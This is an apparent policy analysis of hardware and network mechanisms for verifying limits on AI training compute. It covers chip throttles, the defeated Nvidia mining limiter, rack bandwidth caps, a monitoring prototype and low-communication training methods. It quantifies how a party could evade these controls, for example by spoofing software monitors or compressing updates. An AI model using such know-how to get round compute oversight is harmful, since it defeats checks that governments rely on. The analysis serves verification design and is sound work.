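For a model with 70 billion weights, a step of that accuracy would need 70 billion trials. Each trial takes two forward passes, which together use 4 FLOP per weight per token, compared with 6 for an ordinary training step. The forward-only step would take about 47 billion times as much computation. This figure overstates the slowdown because forward-only methods can make progress with far noisier estimates, but the experiments so far are too small to show by how much.

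Fine-tuning largely avoids the problem. Malladi and colleagues argue that after good pre-training, only a limited number of directions of change in the weights matter for a new task, so the speed of fine-tuning depends on the number of those directions, not the number of weights.

Forward-only training performs much worse in pre-training. Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a MeZO-style method to train a model with 355 million weights from scratch in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*. The model's error stalled near 8.5, while ordinary training brought it below 3.0 in the same number of steps. The forward-only run made practically no progress after the first few thousand steps, so no finite slowdown factor describes it.

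Forward-only training works better with larger populations. Sarkar and colleagues pre-trained their small, six-layer integer model with about a million alterations per step. It finished with a lower error than a model of the same dimensions trained with backward passes on equally large batches of data, but it took around 180 times as many chip-hours. The comparison somewhat favours the forward-only method, because the other model used plain gradient descent, which is weaker than the optimisers developers normally choose for language models.

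Changing the model's structure can also help. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* divides the model into independent parts and trains each on its own share of the text, so that random changes to one part add no noise to the estimates for the others. With 8.44 million weights in total and about 150 chip-hours, two separate parts reached a clearly lower error than one undivided model. The test used about a ten-thousandth as many weights as a 70-billion-weight model, so it gives little evidence about frontier pre-training.

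With the methods published so far, a chip that could only run forward passes would probably slow the pre-training of a large model by far more than the thousandfold target. This bound depends on those methods and is fairly fragile, since researchers have improved them several times since 2023. A cap on traffic between racks would not make up for the weakness of the chip restriction, because chips using evolution strategies exchange a single score for each alteration instead of a full gradient.

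Forward-only chips can also speed up training on other machines. Ma and colleagues kept the ordinary backward pass on a training machine and had a pool of forward-only chips estimate curvature, which indicates how far the training machine can safely move each weight. Rough estimates are enough. A model with 770 million weights reached its target error in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5, and the largest speed-up they report is 2.2 times. They simulated the pool on the same eight H100s that did the training, and assumed that sending data between the pool and the training machine would not be the main bottleneck.

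If this worked at full scale, the verifier would have to count undeclared chips at up to 2.2 times their own capacity. The 1,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example would then contribute 2.8e25 FLOP a year instead of 1.3e25. But a bandwidth cap would largely prevent this, because the training machine has to send a full copy of the weights and receive a list of the same length at each update.

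### Throttles in general-purpose chips

A manufacturer could also leave the chip able to train but add circuits that slow it down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) describes four such throttles, designed to slow down a dangerous AI model while it is running rather than for use in a treaty. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast on-chip store for repeatedly used data, and one acts on the smaller memory inside each core. Each adds at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, a negligible number on a modern chip.

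They tested the throttles in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, separately for the two phases of inference. In the first phase the chip reads the whole prompt at once, and in the second it generates the answer token by token. Expressed as slowdown factors, the results at the deepest setting were:

| Throttle | Reading the prompt | Generating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the cache size | 5 | 1.03 |
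| One-eighth of the cache's response rate | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| One-eighth of the access points to core memory | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Eight times the cache delay | 1.03 | 5 |

Training processes long stretches of text in large batches, so it resembles reading prompts more than writing answers. A smaller cache might therefore slow training about fivefold while barely affecting text generation. Ma and Forzani measured only inference, so the estimate for training rests on this similarity. A user with a long document would also wait up to five times longer for the chip to read it.

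A fivefold reduction is far short of a thousandfold one and would leave the million chips with 2.5e27 FLOP a year, around 125 times GPT-4's training compute. Adding more throttles helps less than their separate effects suggest, because in most of the pairs that the Princeton group tested, the combined slowdown was smaller than the product of the two separate slowdowns. The strongest single throttle they tried, lowering the clock speed of the chip's internal network, slowed prompt reading by a factor of 7.7 but also slowed generation by a factor of 2.4. They set it aside because it affects too many other kinds of work. Nvidia cut raw arithmetic speed instead when it made the H20 for the Chinese market.

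The design assumes nobody can alter the chip's hardware, so it offers little assurance against a state with its own chip engineers unless inspectors can search the chips for hidden features.

Another approach is to control which programs a chip will run. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that run only operations that an international authority has certified, such as inference with a particular model on a particular server. This could also block forward-only training, provided the authority also controlled which weights the owner may load. Other proposals have the chip count its operations and stop at a limit. This sets a firm ceiling on FLOP, but it restricts inference as much as training.

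Counters and locks of this sort would take up little space. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, together occupying less than 1 percent of an H100. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary because software can reach them through the firmware. He cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so an agreement signed today would have to rely on other methods until the early 2030s.

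### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold chips that throttle one kind of work. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculations for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and cut the card's mining speed by about half. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers, and offered miners a separate product.

Within a month Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its driver software that removed the limit. It corrected the mistake and put the limiter on more models. By August 2021 independent programmers had recovered about 70 percent of full mining speed, and in May 2022 NiceHash, a company that serves miners, released software that restored practically all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, after which the limiter no longer mattered. The slowdown factor had fallen from 2 to 1.4 in about six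 months and to about 1 in fifteen months.

The people who defeated the mining limiter wanted mining profits and had far fewer resources than a state. The limiter was also an easier target than a cache limit would be, because it had to detect mining before it could act, and programmers could look for ways to avoid detection. A permanent cut to a physical resource doesn't depend on detection, but it slows every permitted job that needs that resource.

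Nvidia could respond to each failure with a new driver or a new version of the card, but a verifier would have fewer ways to recover. Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws after a chip has left the factory but usually can't fix hardware flaws, and that owners might have to replace millions of expensive chips. Until they did, the verifier would have to calculate the bound as if the affected chips had no throttle.

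## Limiting the bandwidth between racks

Governments could cap the bandwidth between racks without waiting for new chips. How much a cap could slow training depends on how much more traffic training sends between racks than inference does, and published estimates of that difference vary widely.

### From the Fixed Set to a capped rack

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a manufacturer would build the Fixed Set that Kulp and colleagues proposed at RAND, an American research organisation. The manufacturer assembles a group of chips into a pod with a very slow link to the outside and authorises each chip to connect only to the others in the pod. A secure component in the hardware attests to the connections, and the chips disable themselves if they detect altered firmware or an extra chip.

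O'Gara and colleagues compare fixed pods with an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may connect to. A regulator sets the cap and can raise or lower it later. Every chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with. The adjustable cap handles chip failures better. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators replace them routinely, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to securely swap a broken chip in a fixed pod as an open question.

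American policy proposals have applied the same idea to export controls. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests selling chips abroad in fixed sets with low-bandwidth external links, so that buyers could not combine the sets for unauthorised training. Regulators had already used link speed to identify training clusters. According to Ansari, a 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025, required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 1e20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking.

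Scher and Thiergart adapted the Fixed Set so that it could cover the existing stock of chips. Special networking equipment, instead of the chip, would enforce the limit, and inspectors and security cameras would confirm that nobody had changed it. Inspectors would need access to the building, so the limit could not be verified remotely. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high and estimate that development would take under two years.

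The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes further and removes the backend network, which carries gradients between racks. An inspector can see whether the cables are gone. Removing the backend alone would not slow training much, because a modern rack's frontend network is also fast. By rough estimates it carries around a terabyte per second, enough to send the gradient of a model with a trillion weights in a second or two. The frontend's bandwidth therefore has to be capped as well, and that cap causes most of the slowdown.

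### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Scher and Thiergart worked out an example cap from Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. They chose pods of 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the model during most of its pre-training. Inference could run on 16, though larger pods serve users more efficiently. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 810 gigabytes, which is too much for one server with eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of memory but fits in two.

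In ordinary training, each pod sends a gradient of about 810 gigabytes at every step and receives an averaged gradient of the same size. A step took 6.2 seconds, so the traffic is about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

Only tokens need to cross the boundary for inference. Llama has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens of prompt per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would read 40,000 tokens, or 85 kilobytes, per second. Writing answers is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, or 17 kilobytes per second for the pod. Scher and Thiergart used the higher figure, which assumes that the pod does almost nothing but read. They also checked it against the 45 kilobytes per second at which Llama's pods read text during training.

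The gap between 131 gigabytes and 85 kilobytes is a factor of about 1.5 million. But a prover who wanted to train under a cap would use low-communication methods, which let each pod train alone for many steps and then send a compressed update, instead of exchanging full gradients at every step. Scher and Thiergart allowed for exchanges 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller, which together reduce the traffic that training needs by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 megabytes per second. They got this factor by multiplying results from separate experiments, and they call it a large source of error.

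The proposed cap is 125 kilobytes (one megabit) per second in each direction, which is somewhat more than inference needs and about 105 times less than low-communication training needs. An ordinary Ethernet cable carries at least a thousand times as much as the cap allows, so specifying slow standard cables would not enforce it.

Under this cap, a pod would compute for about ten minutes and then need 18 hours to send its update. Even if it kept computing during the transfer, training with all the pods would run about 105 times slower. Meta's training cluster consisted of 128 such pods. One pod training alone would run at 1/128 of the full rate without any outside traffic, so a tighter cap would gain the verifier very little on a site of that size.

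### Dividing the model instead of the data

Pods can also share a training run by each holding some of the model's layers. They then send one another the intermediate results for each token, a list of numbers that the next layer needs. In Llama 405B this list has 16,384 entries of two bytes each, about 15,000 times the size of the token. That ratio is much smaller than the 1.5 million for gradients, so a cap has to cover this method too.

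Scher and Thiergart consider a model designed for the bandwidth cap, with only 5,000 numbers per token. At 125 kilobytes per second, 12.5 tokens could pass between pods each second. Allowing for a hundredfold gain from compression and similar improvements raises this to 1,250. Llama's cluster processed 2.6 million tokens per second in training, so they conclude that training under the cap would be about 2,000 times slower.

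That is the slowdown for a model of Llama's size, but the model in their example is 128 times deeper. If each pod held as many weights as Llama has, every token would take 128 times as much computing. Without a cap, the same chips would process about 20,000 tokens per second, and the cap would reduce FLOP per second by a factor of about 16. Nobody is known to have trained a model that large, with about 50 trillion weights, and the hundredfold compression of intermediate results is an assumption. The example still shows that a cap restricts this method less as models grow. Scher and Thiergart similarly point out that the lists passed between layers grow more slowly than the models do.

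### Loading a model through a narrow link

A cap of 125 kilobytes per second would hinder the permitted work, because loading the 810 gigabytes of Llama 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. An operator would face that delay when switching models or restarting after a fault.

Scher and Thiergart propose equipment with a physical switch between two speeds, one megabit per second and perhaps 400 gigabits per second. The pod could use the fast setting about once every 48 hours, and a camera could record the switch's position. At 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, Llama would load in 16 seconds.

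Too long a fast period would defeat the cap. If the link stayed open for one minute every 48 hours, it could carry 3 terabytes each way, an average of about 17 megabytes per second over the two days. This is more than the 13.1 megabytes per second that low-communication training needs. Even a period just long enough to transfer one copy of Llama raises the average to 4.7 megabytes per second, nearly 40 times the cap.

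Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest several ways to handle loading. The verifier could judge total traffic over a longer time or make exceptions for rare bursts, but both have the weakness just described unless the total is low. Their third suggestion is stronger. The prover first sends the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, and the weights go into the rack only after the server checks that they belong to a permitted model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point out that loading a model moves data in one direction, whereas training moves it in both.

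A fast link that carries data only into the rack would solve most of the problem. The rack could receive a full model every two days, while its outgoing traffic stayed at 125 kilobytes per second, or about 22 gigabytes over the same period. Together with the check on the weights, this would let the operator reload models quickly without giving the racks a fast way to pool their training.

### The 2026 prototype

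The four A100s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested were part of a working prototype from July 2026. They rented its two machines from Microsoft's Azure. A single 100-gigabit-per-second Ethernet link joined the machines, and a program on each one reported the traffic to a separate server every 15 seconds. The server raised an alert when the traffic crossed a threshold.

For prohibited work, they trained two language models across both machines: the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and a version of Mixtral, which activates only some of its weights for each token. Both runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines. For permitted work, they ran three kinds of inference. Text summaries of about 500 words, requested once every two seconds, produced around 10 kilobytes per second. Images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, requested at the same rate, reached about 700 kilobytes per second. Five-second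 video clips needed less bandwidth than images because each clip took so long to compute that transfers were infrequent.

The chosen limit is 1 megabyte per second, with a second alert for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. The hourly limit is stricter for sustained traffic because it averages 556 kilobytes per second. An image server that sustained 700 kilobytes per second would stay under the first limit but exceed the second within the hour.

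They also tested DiLoCo, a low-communication method, by having the two machines train separately for 500 steps before averaging their changes. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still appeared as bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above anything in text inference, and triggered the alert.

Detecting a training run is easier than slowing it down, and the test mainly concerned detection. The ordinary run transferred ten terabytes in about 83 minutes at 2 gigabytes per second. A hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would stretch this to about 116 days, making it roughly 2,000 times slower. DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours under the same limit. If that run otherwise took about as long as the ordinary one, it would be only about 20 times slower. DiLoCo would therefore cut the slowdown by 99 percent, though the alert still worked.

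The monitor's 15-second readings average out short bursts and may miss brief peaks, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the hourly total more reliable. They used ready-made software that doesn't sample any faster, and judged that building a monitor accurate to the millisecond would be a considerable project of its own. A hard limit avoids the sampling problem because it acts on the traffic itself.

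The test cluster's models fitted on one or two chips, whereas a large production model may occupy dozens, spread over many machines that constantly exchange data. A bandwidth cap between neighbouring machines would then block inference, so the cap has to be placed around the whole pod. The test monitor covered only the main Ethernet link and the internal connections of each machine. A production monitor would have to cover every link, including the separate networks that operators use to manage their machines.

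Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software-only version "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the prover's machines and the prover controls everything it reports. They think a company could install it with a few weeks of engineering work.

### Putting the limiter in hardware

A hardware limiter could sit in the chip, in the networking equipment or between the two, and each position has drawbacks. O'Gara and colleagues note that the software operators use to manage a cluster has access to the layout of the whole network, but may be easy to tamper with. A network switch is harder to alter, but can detect only the devices directly attached to it. In the chip, the H100's existing counters also cover the data passing over its links, according to Ansari, and a manufacturer could add logic that keeps the count below a licensed maximum.

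Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo prototyped a bandwidth limit for individual trays in 2026, using data processing units. A tray is a drawer in a rack that holds a few chips, and a data processing unit is a small computer on the network card that handles a server's traffic. It runs its own software, so a limit there doesn't depend on the server's main processor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take the prototype as further evidence that bandwidth limits are practical, but they give no figures for how closely it enforced the limit or how much it slowed inference.

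If the limit applies to each tray instead of the whole rack, each tray needs a much lower cap. A rack of 72 chips with four to a tray has 18 trays, so a cap of 1 megabyte per second on each would let 18 megabytes per second out of the rack. To hold the rack to 1 megabyte per second, each tray would have to be capped at about 56 kilobytes per second, and a busy tray could not use an idle tray's allowance. The limit would have to exempt the fast links between chips inside the rack.

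The same type of unit may also be able to record traffic. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* compares ways of computing a short fingerprint of all the traffic on a link, using either an ordinary processor or a data processing unit. A verifier could later use the fingerprint to check that the prover's record of the traffic is complete.

Security companies and AI developers have commercial reasons to improve this equipment, because limiting outgoing bandwidth also makes model weights harder to steal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that Anthropic already uses such limits for this purpose. Scher and Thiergart explain that preventing theft requires a lower speed than preventing training. If a gradient took ten hours to leave a pod, training would be impractically slow, but ten hours would be fast enough for a thief taking the weights. Anti-theft limits also usually surround a whole data centre,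 so they would not restrict traffic between racks inside it.

### How high the cap has to be

The limit of 1 megabyte per second suited four A100s, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated that a 72-chip rack serving DeepSeek-R1 would need 1.4 megabytes per second, so the limit would cut such a rack's output by about 30 percent. The default range they suggest for negotiations, 1 to 10 megabits per second, is also too low for that rack, since its top end equals 1.25 megabytes per second. For Plan A, a looser limit of 10 megabytes per second per rack has been under discussion, on the view that a typical rack sends and receives a few megabytes per second.

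The table applies all three caps to pods of 128 H100s training a model like Llama 405B, assuming pods can compute and send data at the same time.

| Cap per pod | Slowdown with full gradients at every step | Slowdown with 100 times less traffic | Slowdown with 10,000 times less traffic | Time to load the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 kilobytes per second | 1,050,000 | 10,500 | 105 | 75 days |
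| 1 megabyte per second | 131,000 | 1,310 | 13 | 9 days |
| 10 megabytes per second | 13,100 | 131 | 1.3 | 23 hours |

The largest slowdown factors would not occur in practice, because training in a single pod would limit the slowdown to about 7,800 for a million chips. The column for 10,000 times less traffic matters most to a cautious verifier. In the million-chip example, that column leaves 1.2e26 FLOP a year under the tightest cap, which is six times GPT-4's training compute. The middle cap leaves about 48 times GPT-4's compute and the loosest about 480 times. Scher and Thiergart regard a hundredfold slowdown as prohibitive, as do Sarbakysh and Moskvin, but a government with a million chips could tolerate it, even if a company in a hurry might not.

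The inference rate limits how low a verifier can set the cap. Scher and Thiergart's figures imply about 310 tokens per second for each chip, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume 10,000. Part of the difference comes from the models. Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, while DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion, so it can process far more tokens with the same amount of computation.

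This greatly reduces the protection a cap can give. In Scher and Thiergart's example, low-communication training needs 154 times as much bandwidth as inference, so a cap set at what inference needs would slow training by a factor of 154. For DeepSeek-R1, a 1.34-terabyte gradient every ten seconds, divided by the same 10,000, comes to 13.4 megabytes per second, only nine times what inference on the 72-chip rack would need. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure of 10,000 tokens is a rounded upper estimate, and a slower rack would allow a tighter cap. Still, a design that looks safe for one model can be weak for another, and developers keep finding ways to serve more tokens per chip.

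Compressing the text would allow a much lower bandwidth limit, which would slow training more. Both estimates use about two bytes per token, and Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit is likely to be achievable. At one bit per token, inference would need only 5 kilobytes per second for the Llama pod and 90 for the DeepSeek rack, and the greatest possible slowdowns would rise to about 2,600-fold and 150-fold. This would probably require a language model on each side of the link to predict the text, which uses computing power and adds equipment for the verifier to check. If training really can manage with 10,000 times less traffic, the thousandfold target is out of reach in both examples without such compression.

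### Cached conversations

Large inference services also move cached context between racks. When a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. Operators often use one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers, or move a conversation to a less busy rack, and in both cases the cache has to be transferred.

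Caches are much larger than the text they represent. Llama 405B has 126 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, or about half a megabyte per token. The cache for a 100,000-token conversation is roughly 52 gigabytes, which would take nearly five days to move at 125 kilobytes per second and almost an hour and a half at 10 megabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test such transfers.

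Operators could resend the text instead of the cache. The same 100,000 tokens take up about 210 kilobytes as text and would cross the tightest cap in under two seconds. At the reading speed in Scher and Thiergart's example, the receiving pod would need another two and a half seconds to rebuild the cache. Each rebuild uses some computing, so operators would try to keep each conversation in one rack. They would have to rewrite part of their software, but the cap would not need to be higher.

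A looser rule would let the backend network connect a few racks and would cap only the bandwidth into and out of the group. The drawback is that a group could do more training by itself than a single rack could. Eight racks of 72 H100s, or 576 chips, could perform 7.3e24 FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilisation. With sixteen racks to a group, even the lowest cap could slow training on a million chips by a factor of at most about 870, because one group could still train at full speed.

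### Images, video and computer use

Images and video are harder to accommodate than text. The 700 kilobytes per second in the prototype came from a cluster of four older chips. At the same output per chip, a rack of 72 would send 12.6 megabytes per second, more than all three caps allow, and faster chips would send more. Video used less bandwidth than images in the test, but it would no longer do so if a rack generated it quickly enough for live use.

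Scher and Thiergart say they are unsure how to solve this. They suggest keeping most pods for text and more closely supervising the few that handle images. There would have to be few exceptions, because if 5 percent of racks had a cap too loose to slow training, those racks would keep 5 percent of the site's training capacity, and the site as a whole could never be slowed more than twentyfold. They also suggest compressing images before they cross the boundary, but expect this to be difficult. In the worst case, the agreement would prohibit image and video generation on restricted chips, which they think governments might accept.

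Computer-use agents, which operate a computer by looking at its screen, have the opposite pattern. They take in many screenshots and send back short commands, mostly as text. If each agent received a 500-kilobyte screenshot every five seconds, a rack serving a thousand agents would take in 100 megabytes per second, ten times the loosest cap.

### Separate limits for each direction

This difference is a good reason to set separate limits on incoming and outgoing bandwidth, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. In training across several racks, each rack has to send its own updates and receive those of the others. A tight limit in either direction slows this exchange, so the verifier can put the tight limit on the direction in which inference needs less bandwidth.

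Text inference usually needs less outgoing bandwidth than incoming, so the outgoing cap can be tighter. The Llama pod outputs at most 17 kilobytes per second, and an outgoing cap at that level would slow low-communication training by a factor of about 770, compared with 105 for the symmetrical cap. Pods that mainly generate long answers could run with a very low outgoing limit. The incoming limit could be higher, so that models could process images and screen content as long as they replied in text.

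Incoming traffic can't be unlimited, however, because a rack that receives data quickly can also receive new weights quickly. This matters if other chips do the training and the restricted racks only generate data for it. The weights of DeepSeek-R1, at one byte each, would take 62 days to arrive at 125 kilobytes per second, 19 hours at 10 megabytes per second, and less than two hours at the 100 megabytes per second that a thousand computer-use agents might need. A cap on outgoing traffic alone would give a reasonable bound on training in which every rack contributes gradients, but a much weaker one on reinforcement learning, where racks contribute text.

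## Training that needs little communication

The protection from a bandwidth cap depends on how much data training has to send between racks. Researchers have been reducing that amount for years, mostly because they want to train models across several data centres or on volunteers' machines over the internet.

### The slowdown formula

Suppose each rack holds its own copy of the model, called a replica, trains it alone for a number of steps, and then sends the other racks an update. If the rack can keep computing while the update is in transit, the slowdown factor is

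S = max(1, V / (B × H × t))

Here V is the size of an update in bytes, B the bandwidth in bytes per second, H the number of steps between exchanges, and t the time per step in seconds. V / B is the time needed to send an update, and H × t is the time the rack spends computing the next one. If sending is quicker than computing, the cap does not slow the prover down and S is 1. If sending takes ten times as long as computing, the chips are idle nine-tenths of the time and S is 10. A rack that has to stop computing while it sends has a slightly higher S, equal to 1 + V / (B × H × t).

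The verifier controls only B. V and H depend on the prover's training algorithm, which is what makes the bound conditional.

The size of the model does not affect how much a cap on the link slows training, provided that a rack processes the same number of tokens per step. Doubling the number of weights doubles the size of the update, but it also doubles the computing per token and so the length of the step. The slowdown depends on how many bytes the method sends per weight and how many tokens a rack processes between exchanges. Faster chips process those tokens sooner and then wait for the link, so a given cap slows a rack of new chips more than a rack of old ones.

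### DiLoCo and its successors

In ordinary training, H is 1 and V is a full gradient. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) raised H to 500. Each replica trains on its own share of the text for 500 steps, then subtracts its current weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference. The replicas average these differences, apply the average together with part of the previous round's change, and start the next round from identical weights.

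The main test of DiLoCo used eight replicas of a model with 150 million weights, after a period of ordinary training. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same number of steps and total computing reached 15.30 and exchanged data 500 times as often. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 raised DiLoCo's perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

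Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested whether this carries over to larger models. With an exchange every 30 steps, eight replicas ended with a loss (the usual measure of a model's error in predicting text) 3.9 percent above ordinary training at 35 million weights, but 1.1 percent above it at 2.4 billion. With two replicas, models of 4 and 10 billion weights reached a slightly lower loss than under ordinary training. This trend makes a verifier's job harder, because large models are the ones an agreement is meant to prevent.

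DiLoCo's updates are still as large as the model, which is too large for a rack with capped bandwidth. Charles and colleagues simulated training DeepSeek-V3 with updates exchanged every 300 steps and found that the chips needed 1.7 gigabits per second to be busy even half the time. That is about 210 megabytes per second, over twenty times the loosest cap under discussion.

Later methods therefore also shrink the update. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) sends different groups of weights at different times while training continues, and rounds each change to 4 bits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of the field, puts the bandwidth saving at about 100-fold over ordinary training.

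SparseLoCo, by Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, goes further. Each replica sends only the largest few percent of its changes, at 2 bits each. It stores the remainder and adds it to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets sent. On a model with 512 million weights, eight replicas and 10 billion tokens of text, the results were:

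| Method | Exchanges | Size of an update | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,445 | 1,020 megabytes | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 megabytes | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of changes | 163 | 17 megabytes | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of changes | 163 | 5.5 megabytes | 2.79 |

Sending 3.12 percent of the changes cut total traffic about 890-fold and barely affected the loss. Sending 0.78 percent cut traffic about 2,800-fold but raised the loss more noticeably. With 2 billion weights, 16 replicas and an exchange every 50 steps, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.34 for ordinary training.

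### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of SparseLoCo so far, which pre-trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Each participant supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, enough to train one replica. An average of 16.9 replicas contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20. Every 30 steps, after about 20 minutes of computing, the replicas exchanged updates compressed more than 146-fold relative to 32-bit gradients.

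Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange interrupted computing for only 70 seconds, with connections limited to 110 megabits per second for sending and 500 for receiving. These figures are not quite consistent, because an update compressed 146-fold is still about 2 gigabytes for a model of this size and would take 143 seconds to send at 110 megabits per second. The size of the updates is therefore a safer basis for a bound than the reported pause.

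At 6 FLOP per weight and token, Covenant-72B's training run took about 4.8e23 FLOP, just under half the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement and about a fortieth of GPT-4's training compute. In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues called it the largest run of its kind. Prime Intellect's earlier INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion weights and used DiLoCo on up to 112 H100s, with an exchange every 100 steps. Nous Research's Consilience, also earlier, had 40 billion weights and compressed its updates but exchanged them at every step. A large low-communication run can also turn out badly. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Consilience scored 24 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25 percent, while Covenant-72B scored 67 percent.

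Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models trained in ordinary clusters, K2 (65 billion weights, 1.4 trillion training tokens) and Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens). Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of seven tests and Llama 2 on two. The three models learned from different text, and better text could make up for a less efficient method. The run therefore shows that low-communication training works at 72 billion weights, but not how much extra computing the method needed. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, which Sarfi and colleagues consider impractical at this scale.

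According to Epoch AI, the computing used in such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest ordinary runs. The review expects volunteer projects to run short of chips before they run short of bandwidth, but a government that already owns a million chips doesn't face that shortage.

### A trillion weights under a cap

Covenant-72B's compression works out at about 0.22 bits per weight, so an update for a model with a trillion weights would take up 27 gigabytes. If a step lasts 10 seconds and racks exchange updates every 30 steps, each rack computes for 300 seconds between exchanges. The formula then gives:

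| Cap per rack | Time to send an update | Slowdown | Training left in a year on a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second | 46 minutes | 9 | 1.4e27 FLOP (70 × GPT-4) |
| 1 megabyte per second | 7.6 hours | 91 | 1.4e26 FLOP (7 × GPT-4) |
| 125 kilobytes per second | 2.5 days | 730 | 1.7e25 FLOP (0.9 × GPT-4) |

If the racks couldn't compute while sending, the slowdown at the loosest cap would be 10 instead of 9, and the slowdowns at the other two caps would hardly change.

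Covenant-72B's figures imply that its training used about 2,200 times less traffic than exchanging a 16-bit gradient at every step would have. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction when they proposed their cap in 2024. Now that a real run has come within a factor of five of that allowance, the allowance no longer leaves much safety margin.

### From 20 replicas to thousands

A million chips in racks of 72 make about 13,900 racks, but Covenant-72B never combined more than 20 replicas at a time. The published experiments suggest that adding replicas brings steadily smaller gains. Douillard and colleagues used eight times as much computing when they went from 8 replicas to 64, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. Sarfi and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed and exchanged updates every 50 steps. Their best loss rose from 2.78 with 8 replicas to 2.88 with 32, while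 the loss from ordinary training stayed at 2.69. Ordinary training could reach 2.88 with about a quarter of the computing, according to the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted.

Extrapolations of this penalty to thousands of replicas differ widely. Epoch AI estimates that going from one replica to eight is about equivalent to losing a third of the computing, and that at the same rate 10,000 replicas would need six times as much computing as ordinary training. The losses reported by Sarfi and colleagues imply that the penalty doubles with each fourfold increase in replicas, which would make it about 90-fold for 13,900 racks. Their models were small, however, and Charles and colleagues found that the penalty shrinks as models grow. A safe bound should therefore assume no penalty.

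The return traffic is a more reliable obstacle. Each Covenant-72B participant downloaded the updates of all the others. If 13,900 racks trained a model with a trillion weights this way, each rack would have to receive about 380 terabytes per exchange, which would take more than a year at 10 megabytes per second. So the updates would have to be added together before the total was sent back. But each replica sends a different 1.6 percent of its changes, so the total of thousands of updates includes a change to nearly every weight. At 2 bits per weight, the total would be 250 gigabytes, and training at the loosest cap would slow by a factor of 83 instead of 9. The factor of 9 assumes that the total can be compressed as tightly as a single update without harming training, which nobody has demonstrated with thousands of replicas.

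### How rare exchanges can become

A prover might also try to exchange updates less often. In the experiments with SparseLoCo, this saved less than the formula suggests, because replicas that train alone for longer need to exchange more information. With an exchange every 15 steps, sending about 3 percent of the changes gave the best loss. With an exchange every 50 steps, the best share was about 12.5 percent. The updates were four times as large but the interval between them was only 3.3 times as long, so total traffic didn't fall, and the loss was higher.

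Racks would also exchange data less often if each processed a larger batch of text before changing its weights, because each step would take longer. The gradient from any one piece of text is a noisy estimate of the best direction to change the weights, and averaging over more text removes some of the noise. Beyond the critical batch size, little noise remains, and adding more text to the same step helps little. In Douillard and colleagues' baselines, ordinary training with eight times as much computing reached a perplexity of 15.30 when the extra computing went to larger batches and 14.72 when it went to more steps (lower is better).

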